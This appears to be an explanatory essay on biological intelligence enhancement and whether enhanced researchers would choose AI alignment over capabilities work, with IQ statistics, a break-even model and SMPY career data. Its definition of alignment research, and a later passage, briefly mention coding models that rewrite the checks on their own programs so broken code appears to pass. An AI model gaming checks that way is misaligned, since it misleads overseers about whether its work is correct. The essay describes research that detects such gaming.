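# Career destinations of profoundly gifted people and whether enhanced researchers would choose alignment

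## Biological enhancement and the question of career choice

Biological enhancement means raising human intelligence through methods such as embryo selection or gene editing. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI favour it because they think today's researchers are not able enough to make very capable AI safe, but that more able ones might be. Whether it would help depends partly on what work extremely able people would choose if there were many more of them. Some might try to make AI safe, while others might build more powerful AI, trade securities, practise medicine or prove theorems.

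*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. An example is building a test to catch a coding model that has learned to rewrite the checks on its own program so that broken code appears to pass. *Capabilities research* is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever their aims, such as finding a training method that lets a model solve harder mathematics problems with the same computing power. Some work is both. Training chatbots on human ratings of their answers made them follow instructions better, which is an alignment result, and also made them much more useful as products.

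### The proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the alignment problem is solvable in principle, but worry that people are far from solving it and cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely feels right. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. The world survived the alchemists' errors, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not survive a similar error about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

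One popular alternative is to have AI do the alignment research. Some advocates of enhancement object that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human scientists cannot would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. Enhanced humans worry them less because they would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else. These advocates have in mind researchers somewhat more capable than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, who could notice when they were rationalising and tell when an idea would fail. They cite Einstein, who arrived at general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. His case is good evidence that such insight exists, but weaker evidence that more IQ points would make it common.

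Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, works on human intelligence amplification (HIA, another name for enhancement). In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he shares the hope and addresses the worry that many of the new geniuses would build dangerous AI instead. Yudkowsky and Soares write of a large number of researchers who start out visibly altruistic, are enhanced slowly and work in a carefully designed institution. Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, sees the benefit in making enhancement widely available, in which case no institution would choose who gets it or what they do afterwards. Even a carefully designed institution would have trouble controlling its researchers' motives if it relied on embryos, because nobody can tell at conception what a child will care about at 20, whereas a recruiter can interview an adult volunteer.

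### What the IQ numbers mean

An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve, so about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115. Above 115, scores become rarer slowly at first and then very fast.

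| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 156 | 3.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |

The bottom rows are calculated from the formula for the curve. No test can reliably distinguish an IQ of 175 from one of 190, because too few such people exist to calibrate it.

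Psychologists call people *profoundly gifted* if they are in the top 1 in 10,000 of their age group in mathematical or verbal reasoning, which corresponds to an IQ of about 156. A country of 340 million has about 34,000 people at that level in either ability.

Advocates of "strong" enhancement usually talk about gains of 30 to 50 IQ points. A gain of 30 points would take an average person to 130, a level reached by about 1 person in 44, while 50 points would take them to 150, reached by about 1 in 2,300. Someone who would otherwise have had an IQ of 130 would reach 180 with the larger gain. If IQ follows a bell curve, only about 16 people in a country of 340 million score that high.

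Small gains also matter when many people get them, because they increase the number of people with very high scores by the largest proportion. Among 10,000 children of average parents, one would ordinarily be profoundly gifted. If every child gained 7 IQ points and the spread stayed the same, about six would be. A gain of 30 points would produce roughly 430, and 50 points about 3,500.

### Routes to enhancement

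*Embryo selection* is the only route that parents can buy in 2026. Couples who want one child through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A company reads each embryo's DNA and computes a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and the parents use the scores to choose. According to Michigan Public (2026), the American company Orchid Health calculates only health risks, its competitor Herasight also predicts IQ, and Nucleus Genomics in New York adds minor traits such as left-handedness. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) reported that Nucleus still offered intelligence predictions in December 2026.

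Nucleus published its estimate of the gain that September. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that the company expects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise pick at random gain only the difference between the average embryo and the best one, which Nucleus puts at about 7.2 points.

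Nucleus's score explains about 19% of the variance in measured cognitive ability, so its predictions across a population have a standard deviation of √0.19 × 15, or about 6.5 IQ points. Embryos from one couple have about half the genetic variance of the population, which reduces the figure to 6.5/√2, or 4.6 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of ten embryos would have a predicted IQ about 1.54 × 4.6, or 7.1 points, above the couple's average.

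That average comes from a model, and nobody has tested the children. Nucleus checked its score against about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a British health database. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* explains why siblings are the right comparison. Scores for cognitive traits partly reflect differences between families, such as the homes that parents provide, and those differences don't help in choosing between two embryos of the same couple.

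Even a sound score leaves most of the difference between siblings unpredicted. Siblings' IQs typically vary around the family average with a standard deviation of 10 or 11 points, while the differences the score predicts have a standard deviation of only 4.6. Selection could therefore raise the average by 7 points and still often miss the embryo that would have become the cleverest adult. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could pick out the embryo with the highest adult IQ. The company plans to appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

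Medical societies are even less enthusiastic. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) places the selection of nonmedical traits outside the scope of its field and wants even polygenic screening for disease confined to supervised research for now. Neither position stops companies from selling the service. Live Science (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before it is used on embryos. UC Davis, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the customers so far include many wealthy parents from the technology industry, some paying up to $50,000.

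Better polygenic scores would increase the gain from embryo selection, but only up to a limit. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern estimated from the genetic evidence of 2016 and 2017 that selecting the best of ten embryos could add at most about 9 IQ points.

In vitro gametogenesis, which would turn ordinary body cells or stem cells into eggs or sperm, would increase the number of embryos, which also limits selection. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* describes the technique as a priority for the selection business, but no clinic offers it. More embryos bring diminishing returns. With a score as good as the one Nucleus claims, the best of 100 embryos would gain about 12 points and the best of 1,000 about 15. To reach 30 or 50, laboratories would probably have to repeat the process several times before any child is born, each time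 making new eggs and sperm from the best embryos, combining them and selecting again.

*Gene editing* changes the DNA of an embryo directly. The physicist Stephen Hsu described how much improvement is theoretically possible in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). If 10,000 variants affect intelligence, and a person independently has an even chance of inheriting the helpful version of each, people would have 5,000 helpful versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A person with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above the mean, while the ablest people who have ever lived are perhaps six above it. This is not a forecast of IQs of 1,600, because the effects of genes may not keep adding up so simply at the extremes. Hsu argues that ordinary human variation still leaves plenty of room above von Neumann. He also cites maize, in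 which more than a century of selection has moved the high-oil and low-oil strains 32 of the original standard deviations apart, although maize breeders could discard failures in a way that would be unacceptable with people.

Nobody sells embryo editing for intelligence, and large gains would be difficult to achieve that way. If 10,000 variants of equal effect and frequency produced all the variation in IQ, each copy would raise IQ by about a fifth of a point, so a gain of 30 points would take about 140 correct edits in one embryo. Geneticists would also have to distinguish the variants that affect IQ from those that are only located near them, and make the edits without damaging the embryo.

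*Adult methods*, such as brain implants or drugs that make brain tissue more adaptable, would be much faster because there would be no wait for children to grow up. They would also let an institution recruit people whose motives it already knew. None has produced a gain close to 30 points.

### Whether there is time

A child conceived in 2030 will turn 20 around 2050 and would finish a doctorate some years later, by which time AI may have changed a great deal. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), made in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance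 that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, had a median of 2047.

Multiplying the 80% by one half gives very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so a child conceived in 2030 would be somewhat more likely than not to turn 20 before it arrives. The enhancement plan probably has less time than this suggests. The definition of AGI covers every desk job, and AI could take over most AI research, including alignment, long before it outdid the best lawyers and architects. Progress may also be faster than the experts forecast. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR measured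 3.1 hours on a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before the survey had closed. Another group of forecasters wrote in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that their expected dates had moved slightly closer.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not dispute any of this. They say that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development, and that governments would first have to shut down the AI companies so that a large number of enhanced researchers had years or decades to work. After a shutdown, alignment would no longer have to compete with legal AI companies for these researchers, but mainly with finance, medicine and the rest of science.

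Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about timing. He thinks there is a substantial chance that enhanced children will grow up in time, and that speeding up the technology is worth doing in any case. He believes that with roughly $200 million to $1 billion, strong methods that combine lab-made eggs or sperm with repeated editing or selection could be technically ready in five to ten years. He grants that the children would then have to grow up, and that regulators and slow uptake would add delay. Work that started now would yield its first 20-year-olds between about 2051 and 2056. If regulators insisted on watching one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before allowing larger changes, the date would move into the 2070s.

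There are no enhanced adults yet whose careers could test any of this. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* dates the first announced birth after polygenic selection to 2021, and the company involved was predicting disease risk. That child is in primary school or about to start.

The existing evidence is about people who have not been enhanced. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) has followed gifted American children into adult life since 1971, and there are career records for mathematics olympiad medallists and research mathematicians. Economists have measured how far pay and research funding draw able people from one field to another. There is also information on salaries and job openings at AI companies, trading firms and alignment groups. The most relevant evidence comes from able people who have already heard the case for alignment work and decided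 how to respond.

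## Arguments about what enhanced people would choose

There are no enhanced adults to ask, so advocates and critics of enhancement reason from how intelligence affects people and what society rewards. Benson-Tilsen has made both cases. *HIA and X-risk part 1* explains why he expects enhancement to reduce the danger from AGI, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason he can think of why enhancement might increase that danger. He wrote the second essay as an exercise in doubting his own work, and he warns that he considers many of its arguments false or misleadingly presented, although some give him "real pause". In *New cause area*, a March 2026 post in which he asks effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) to support enhancement, he still thought it would probably help but said he was not sure.

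Both essays assume that alignment is extremely hard and that AGI would kill everyone if anyone built it before alignment was solved. Many AI researchers would dispute one or both assumptions. Benson-Tilsen also assumes wide access to enhancement, partly because that is the harder case to defend.

### Why smarter people might turn to alignment

The optimistic case begins with the fact that almost nobody wants to die. Benson-Tilsen thinks that even most leaders of capabilities research would stop if they understood that their work would kill them, and that intelligence makes this easier to understand. He imagines someone who has played with exponential growth since age eight seeing the first thousand cases of a pandemic and an estimate of how many people each patient infects. That person is afraid immediately and knows roughly how soon the danger will arrive. A sufficiently able AI researcher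 might feel the same about a machine that can improve itself.

One objection is that clever people are also good at deceiving themselves, especially when their salaries depend on it. Benson-Tilsen accepts this but thinks self-deception gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. People recoil from a needle that has just been in someone with HIV, even though they cannot see the virus, because they know what it does. He expects that people who understood AI well enough would react to it the same way.

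The needle comparison favors the argument, because people know what HIV does from the millions it has killed, whereas Benson-Tilsen believes that the first serious mistake with AGI would be the last. Enhanced people would have to be convinced by arguments and by experiments on weaker systems, and able people often disagree about such evidence. The argument also depends on the danger being real. If the risk from AGI were small, cleverer people would presumably notice and many would keep building it, so someone who doubts the danger has little reason to expect a rush into alignment.

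Enhanced people could affect the balance without doing any alignment research. Today a capabilities researcher can dismiss warnings from clever outsiders by saying they don't know how the technology works. That would be harder if many people were plainly more able and better informed about AI, and nearly all of them said that nobody should build AGI. Benson-Tilsen calls this "proof by intimidation". He expects it to damage AI researchers' morale and make it harder for them to work together, even if companies hired many people with more modest enhancements.

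This would require the most capable people to agree almost unanimously, and he explains in his second essay how that could go wrong. The first large group of enhanced people might form a close community, make the same mistakes and fail to correct one another. If they agreed that they could build AGI safely, the public might believe them for the same reason it would have believed their warnings.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks enhancement could change why gifted children become interested in AI. He suspects that some now turn to it after being bullied or stifled at school, or because they had too few peers and got used to ambitious solo projects. With plenty of equally clever friends, they might prefer doing science together to building a machine that does science. He guesses that between 4% and 40% of the gifted people who try to build AGI do so because of a bad childhood, a wide range that mostly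 reflects how little anyone knows. A related argument is that millions of geniuses working on cancer and ageing would weaken the public case for AGI, which rests largely on its promised cures and inventions.

His remaining argument is that it is easier to harm than to help. Cutting a patient open takes less knowledge than surgery, and he thinks building a powerful AI similarly takes less understanding than building one that is also good for people. Capabilities researchers can also try again when something fails. If alignment researchers get only one attempt with a system strong enough to kill everyone, they need to work out much more in advance. Alignment would then be short of ideas rather than labour, and a few exceptional recruits could matter more than many ordinary ones.

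How exceptional enhanced people would need to be is guesswork. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen sets the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 205, because he doubts that today's population can solve the necessary philosophical problems in the few decades available. If the bell curve held that far out, about one person in a trillion would reach that level, so probably nobody ever has.

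Some people worry that society would steer these geniuses into capabilities work. He replies that solving this problem also takes more brainpower. That may be true in the long run, but AI companies would already be hiring when the first enhanced adults chose their jobs, before those adults had reformed anything.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that the smartest humans share everyone else's basic prosocial motives. That gives us reason to expect that enhanced people wouldn't want to harm others, but less reason to expect them to choose alignment research. People with those motives also want money and interesting work, and hardly any of them work on alignment.

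### Why they might build AI instead

For the pessimistic case, Benson-Tilsen divides capabilities research into two kinds. "Red" research scales up ideas that already work, with large data centres, high salaries and a lot of publicity. "Blue" research looks for fundamentally new ideas about how to build a mind, and people can do it by talking to each other and using ordinary computers.

Money and status attract people to red research. Benson-Tilsen notes that the field grew quickly when warnings about AI were already common, so the warnings evidently did not keep people away. This growth is the closest he comes to direct evidence on career choice. Enhanced children would grow up hearing the same warnings and seeing the same salaries, and rich companies could target them for recruitment. An optimist could answer that most people who hear the warnings do not follow the arguments behind them,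 and that enhancement would improve people's ability to do so.

Blue research appeals to a different motive. Benson-Tilsen guesses that very clever people tend to like ambitious technical puzzles they can work on alone with a computer. Designing a mind and aligning one are both excellent puzzles, but an alignment researcher may wait years to learn whether an answer is right, while a capabilities researcher whose idea fails usually finds out when the program runs.

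Society also does little to reward long-term altruism. The benefits of alignment research, or of deciding not to build AGI, go to everyone and may take decades to arrive, so the person who does the work gets very little of them. Benson-Tilsen thinks this also discourages people indirectly. He compares it to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory where hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the others to leave does better to hunt hares. Similarly, someone who sees fraud and short-term thinking everywhere has less reason to make sacrifices for a future that other people seem willing to throw away. Raising people's IQ would not change these rewards, and might make people more aware of them.

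Other arguments concern how unusual enhanced people would be. Parents and teachers pass on values by methods that suit ordinary children, and campaigners developed their explanations of AI risk by talking to ordinary adults. These methods and explanations may work less well on someone far cleverer than everyone they know. Parents willing to use a controversial technology may also be unusually confident and impatient with rules, and may raise their children to be the same. Benson-Tilsen's most general worry is that enhancement would add ability without wisdom. He compares it to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult but not the self-control.

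He also doubts that alignment could use the talent as well as capabilities research could. Capabilities researchers have many experiments to run and can quickly see which ones worked. Their ideas also combine well, since a new training method may work with many model designs and datasets. Many people can therefore make progress on separate projects at once, and the field can borrow from advances in hardware or neuroscience.

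He says alignment researchers more often discover why a whole class of solutions will fail. He compares this to the P versus NP problem in computer science, where researchers have proved that several natural kinds of proof cannot work. A newcomer who doesn't learn those results first will probably waste years on a method that others have ruled out. Alignment also depends more on traits that IQ tests measure badly, such as patience, humility and the willingness to abandon a fascinating line of work when it isn't helping.

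Benson-Tilsen's description fits theoretical work on future AGI better than it fits much current alignment research. For example, researchers who build tests to catch coding models cheating get results quickly, and several teams can build different tests at the same time. He answers that the most important problems will appear only in real AGI, so quick results on present systems provide little evidence about them.

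He expects alignment to benefit mainly from extremely able people, while capabilities research would also benefit from a larger number of moderately able ones. If he is right, selecting among ten embryos, which adds perhaps 7 IQ points, would favour capabilities. A technology that added 50 points would be better for alignment, provided enough of the people it produced wanted to do the work.

### How many might join

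Participants in an online discussion of genetically engineered "superbabies" disagreed about how many enhanced people would choose to work on alignment. One thought that if enhancement produced people seven standard deviations above average, a good share would work out for themselves that alignment deserved their attention. Another replied that greater intelligence changes people's values very little, and that enhanced people might never come across the argument for alignment work or might find other problems more worthwhile, as the mathematicians Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers apparently have. The sceptic expected at most 300 to 500 new alignment researchers over 15 to 25 years.

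The optimist answered that, if the danger is real, anyone who cares about solving problems should come to see alignment as the most important one. Some enhanced people might prefer mathematical puzzles, but it would be surprising if all did, and the optimist would consider that outcome a failure of the enhancement. The aim was to produce some people who were caring and wise as well as clever, and who would not need to be persuaded to work on alignment. But this assumes a technology that can select for care and wisdom, which companies that screen embryos for intelligence do not offer.

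The two disagree more about the motives than about the consequences. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers did technical AI safety research that year, up from about 300 in 2022. Even the sceptic's maximum number of recruits would increase the 2025 workforce by 50% to 83%. If each recruit did the work of five ordinary researchers, the field's output would be three and a half to five times as large. The field may be much bigger by the time any enhanced child grows up, in which case the same recruits would be a proportionally smaller addition.

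A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* is more pessimistic. Assuming their own IQ is 145, the commenter calculates that about 11 million people are smarter, yet almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI. Ten years ago, the explanation could have been that they had never thought about it, but that is less plausible now. The commenter concludes that intelligence adds surprisingly little to strategic competence, the ability to notice which problems matter and act on them. If so, enhancement could make the world's problems harder without making people any better at choosing which ones to work on.

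A commenter objected that the figure of 11 million assumes an average IQ of 100 worldwide. Test makers set that average using people in rich, healthy countries, and a lower world average greatly reduces the number of very high scores. When the commenter asked AI models to recalculate, an average of 90 everywhere gave about 1 million people, and separate figures for different countries and regions gave 7.5 million. The correction hardly affects the argument. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the whole field at around 1,100 people, including about 500 in non-technical work. Even if all of them had IQs above 145, they would be about 1 in 900 of the people in the smallest estimate.

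Two other replies are better. The first is that people with an IQ of 145 are far below the level the optimists have in mind, although Tao is a harder case for the optimists. The second is that most of those millions aren't building AI either, but work in other fields such as medicine, law and engineering. Their indifference to alignment suggests that few enhanced people would choose it, but doesn't show how many would choose capabilities, and the effect on the race between the two fields depends on both numbers.

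### The break-even ratio

Let *A* be the number of people doing alignment research and *C* the number doing capabilities research. Suppose *N* enhanced people start work, each as productive as *p* ordinary researchers. A share *a* of them enters alignment and a share *c* enters capabilities.

The alignment workforce then grows by the equivalent of *paN* ordinary researchers, which is a proportional increase of *paN/A*. Capabilities grows by *pcN/C*. Alignment gains on capabilities if

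*paN/A* > *pcN/C*.

Both *p* and *N* appear on each side, so they cancel:

*a/c* > *A/C*.

The *break-even ratio*, *A/C*, is the number of enhanced people who must enter alignment for each one who enters capabilities to keep the balance between the fields unchanged. It does not depend on the cohort's size or ability, as long as its members are equally productive in both fields. People who become doctors or traders do not affect it either.

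Suppose there are 1,000 alignment researchers and 50,000 capabilities researchers. The break-even ratio is then one entrant to alignment for every 50 to capabilities. Now add 1,000 enhanced people, each worth five ordinary researchers. If 2% of them enter alignment, those 20 people do the work of 100, and the field grows by 10%. If 20% enter capabilities, those 200 people do the work of 1,000, and that field grows by 2%. Alignment grows faster even though ten times as many enhanced people enter capabilities. With 200 entering capabilities, four entering alignment would be enough to break even.

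The ratio is hard to estimate because sources differ on whom to count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that there are 600 technical safety workers, which is probably low, since its author acknowledged in a comment that it missed some organisations. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference work, notes that this estimate covers organisations that describe their work as AI safety, while the careers charity 80,000 Hours counts "several thousand people" working on major AI risks by including researchers at large AI companies and universities. If the narrower count kept growing at its 2022 to 2025 rate of about 26% a year, it would reach around 750 in 2026.

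Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that 100,000 researchers worked on AI capabilities, against 300 on alignment. He pointed out that 30,000 people had attended ICML, a single machine-learning conference. The capabilities figure is a guess, and it is old for such a fast-growing field. It is also broad, because many people at such conferences work on topics such as medical imaging or film recommendation, which may do little to bring AGI closer.

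The table applies the same cohort to several combinations. The figure of 3,000 is a reading of "several thousand", and 10,000 is purely an assumption about how many capabilities researchers might be working towards more general AI.

| Alignment researchers | Capabilities researchers | Break-even ratio | Growth in alignment | Growth in capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (illustrative) | 50,000 (illustrative) | 1 to 50 | 10% | 2% |
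| 600 | 100,000 | 1 to 167 | 17% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 100,000 | 1 to 33 | 3% | 1% |
| 600 | 10,000 | 1 to 17 | 17% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 1 to 3 | 3% | 10% |

With the published estimates of 600 people in alignment and 100,000 in capabilities, alignment breaks even if it gains one enhanced recruit for every 167 who join capabilities. In the last row it needs almost one for every three, so the same cohort helps capabilities more. That row is too pessimistic because it counts alignment broadly and capabilities narrowly. A fair comparison would apply one standard to both fields, counting either everyone whose work is relevant or only those working directly on the most advanced systems. The break-even ratio would probably still favour alignment, but by less than Aschenbrenner's figures imply.

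The relevant ratio is also the one at the time enhanced people start work, perhaps around 2050. If both fields have grown tenfold by then, the break-even ratio will be the same, but the cohort's proportional contribution will be a tenth as large. Enhancement might also affect the balance before any enhanced child grows up. Benson-Tilsen suggests that AI developers could hurry for fear that enhanced people would overtake or stop them.

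### When the simple model fails

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that an enhanced person is equally productive in either field. If one is worth *pₐ* ordinary researchers in alignment and *p꜀* in capabilities, the condition becomes

*a/c* > (*A/C*) × (*p꜀/pₐ*).

If Benson-Tilsen's pessimistic description is correct, and an enhanced person in the illustrative example does the work of ten people in capabilities but only two in alignment, the break-even ratio rises from one in 50 to one in 10. The 20 people who enter alignment then add 4% to their field, and the 200 who enter capabilities also add 4% to theirs, so alignment no longer has an advantage. If alignment is actually the field that is short of ideas, the break-even ratio falls instead.

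The model has a more serious problem if some discoveries are beyond ordinary researchers altogether. It treats one enhanced person as equivalent to five ordinary ones, but advocates of enhancement often say that no number of ordinary researchers would be enough. If alignment needs one crucial idea and each enhanced recruit has a 5% chance of finding it, twenty recruits would together have a 64% chance, and the existing 1,000 researchers would make no difference.

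But the same could be true of capabilities. If AGI also needs an idea that only enhanced people can find, and each of the 200 who enter capabilities has the same 5% chance of finding it, someone almost certainly will. The comparison is then between 20 people in alignment and 200 in capabilities, and the small size of the existing alignment field no longer matters. Benson-Tilsen expects Blue research to be one of the main beneficiaries of enhancement because it depends on difficult ideas. Anyone who argues that alignment needs geniuses therefore has to explain why AGI does not. One possible reason is that Red research could reach AGI by scaling up methods that already work.

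*Serial work* is work in which each step depends on the last, so extra people cannot do all the steps at once. Suppose half of alignment research is serial but only a tenth of capabilities research is. Doubling the number of researchers would halve the time needed for the rest of each, so alignment would take 75% as long as before and capabilities 55%. The same proportional increase in people would therefore help capabilities more. However, researchers who are quicker at each step also shorten serial work. Five ordinary mathematicians cannot replace one who finds each step in a fifth of the time. If enhanced researchers are quicker in this way, serial work is a reason to want them in alignment.

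*Computing power* may limit what capabilities researchers can do, since a new idea is of little use to a team that can't test it. Suppose that doubling both researchers and computing power would double progress in capabilities, while doubling either alone would multiply it by only about 1.4. A 2% increase in researchers would then speed up progress by about 1%. If alignment had no such limit, the break-even ratio would fall from one in 50 to one in 100. But alignment researchers also run experiments, and if they faced the same limit, the ratio would still be one in 50. Enhanced researchers might also find methods that need less computing power, which would loosen the limit.

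AI systems that do research would make everyone's career choices matter less. If they did nine-tenths of the work in both fields, the cohort would add 1% to alignment and 0.2% to capabilities, instead of 10% and 2%, and the break-even ratio would stay the same. If they did nine-tenths of the capabilities work but only half of the alignment work, the ratio would fall to one in 250. That would not be very reassuring, because the ratio would fall only as capabilities pulled further ahead of alignment.

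People might still matter as judges of what AI systems produced. The two participants in the superbabies discussion also disagreed about this. The sceptic thought preparing to automate alignment research was probably the most valuable thing anyone could do. The optimist gave unenhanced humans less than a 10% chance of aligning superintelligence in time, and thought somebody would always have to understand in detail how the AI was being steered. If so, a few people who could tell whether a persuasive proposal was actually sound could contribute far more than their numbers suggest.

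*Alignment work that also improves capabilities* affects the break-even ratio less than one might expect. Suppose that every alignment researcher also contributes half as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. The 20 enhanced people in alignment then add the equivalent of 50 capabilities researchers, on top of the 1,000 added by the enhanced people in capabilities. But the 1,000 ordinary alignment researchers already contributed the equivalent of 500, so capabilities grows from 50,500 to 51,550, or about 2.1%. The break-even ratio is still exactly one in 50. It would rise only if enhanced people's alignment work helped capabilities unusually much, for example because a deep theory of how minds work was useful for building any kind of mind.

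### Why equal speed-ups would not help

Passing the break-even ratio improves alignment's position relative to capabilities, but AGI may still arrive before alignment is solved. Suppose that at the present pace capabilities researchers will build AGI in 20 years, while alignment researchers need 30 to learn how to make it safe. If enhancement doubles the speed of both groups, AGI arrives in 10 years and the alignment solution in 15. The gap shrinks from 10 years to 5, but AGI still comes first, and it arrives 10 years sooner.

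To finish first, alignment would have to speed up by at least 50% more than capabilities. The illustrative cohort would have a much smaller effect. If each field's speed is proportional to its workforce, growth of 10% in alignment and 2% in capabilities would reduce the time needed to 27.3 years for alignment and 19.6 years for AGI. The cohort would change which finishes first only if the two times were already close. For example, if alignment needed 21 years instead of 30, the cohort would reduce that to 19.1, and alignment would finish about six months before AGI.

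Benson-Tilsen adds that the race is uneven even if alignment catches up, because people who want to build an aligned AGI have to make most of the same capabilities advances as people who don't care whether it is aligned, and then solve alignment as well.

Faster research would also leave less time for political work that smarter researchers cannot speed up. Voters and politicians have to understand the danger and decide what to do, and governments have to negotiate with one another. Most of the people involved would be unenhanced adults born before enhancement began. An international agreement that takes 12 years to negotiate would be ready before an AGI that arrives in 20 years, but not before one that arrives in 10.

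The shutdown that Yudkowsky and Soares want first would remove this time pressure. If it worked, every recruit to alignment would bring a solution closer while nobody brought AGI closer, so the break-even ratio would no longer matter. The shutdown would have to cover more than the AI companies, though. Governments can find a large data centre by its demand for electricity and chips, but Blue research needs neither, and Benson-Tilsen expects enhanced people to speed up that part of capabilities research most directly.

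## Where the profoundly gifted work by age 50

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) is the best available record of the careers that extremely able people choose. Its researchers picked most participants by test score at about age 12, so it includes people who became schoolteachers or helped run a chauffeur service. A study that started with famous scientists and looked back at their childhoods would miss equally able people in such jobs. SMPY's results are a natural first guess at how an enhanced cohort might divide among careers.

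### Finding the top 1 in 10,000

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded SMPY at Johns Hopkins in 1971, and Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski later directed it from Vanderbilt. The study covers more than 5,000 people in five cohorts, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*.

A test made for 12-year-olds cannot separate the top 1 in 100 from the top 1 in 10,000, because both groups get almost every question right. Stanley instead gave gifted children the SAT, a college entrance exam that Americans usually take at 17 or 18. Its mathematical and verbal parts were each scored out of 800. A child who scored at least 500 in mathematics or 430 in verbal reasoning before age 13 was in the top 1 in 200 for that ability. The profoundly gifted, in the top 1 in 10,000, scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in verbal reasoning.

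SMPY identified its profoundly gifted cohort between 1980 and 1983. Two cohorts from the 1970s contain people in the top 1% and the top 0.5%. In 1992 SMPY added 714 doctoral students, aged about 25, from the 15 highest-ranked American graduate programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). These students are a useful comparison because they had already chosen science. Their test scores were closer to those of the top 0.5% than to those of the top 0.01%.

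SMPY surveyed the profoundly gifted cohort at about age 50, in 2017 and 2018, and 334 of its 485 members (69%) answered. Among the doctoral students, 525 (74%) answered. Those rates are good after so many years, but the respondents were not quite typical. The profoundly gifted men who answered had scored 27 points higher in mathematics at age 12 than the men who didn't, and 28 points lower in verbal reasoning. The women differed in the same direction. Children who are stronger in mathematics more often end up in technical jobs, so the survey probably slightly overstates the share of the cohort in those jobs.

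### Jobs at 38

*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) followed 320 members of the cohort into their early 20s and found them pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate.

*Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed up the same 320 people. It combined a survey from age 33 with online searches at about age 38 for their employers, job titles, patents and publications. By then 142 people, or 44%, had a PhD, a medical degree or a law doctorate, compared with about 2% of Americans. About 11% had academic tenure, and 7.5% had it at a research-intensive university. The group included 19 physicians, 14 lawyers and 14 people who had founded companies.

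*The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Maturity* (Kell and Lubinski, 2014) has a chart that sorts 251 of these people into 25 occupations. The table combines some of the smaller categories.

| Occupation at 38 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Management and administration | 60 | 24% |
| Software and other computing | 45 | 18% |
| University teaching | 38 | 15% |
| Medicine (physicians) | 19 | 8% |
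| Natural science and mathematics, outside university teaching | 16 | 6% |
| Law | 14 | 6% |
| Engineering other than software | 14 | 6% |
| Electronics and technical work | 11 | 4% |
| Schoolteaching | 10 | 4% |
| Arts and writing | 9 | 4% |
| Sales | 7 | 3% |
| Other | 8 | 3% |

The chart omits the other 69 people in the sample, so the true shares could differ somewhat. If none of the 69 worked in computing, for example, its share would fall from 18% to 14%.

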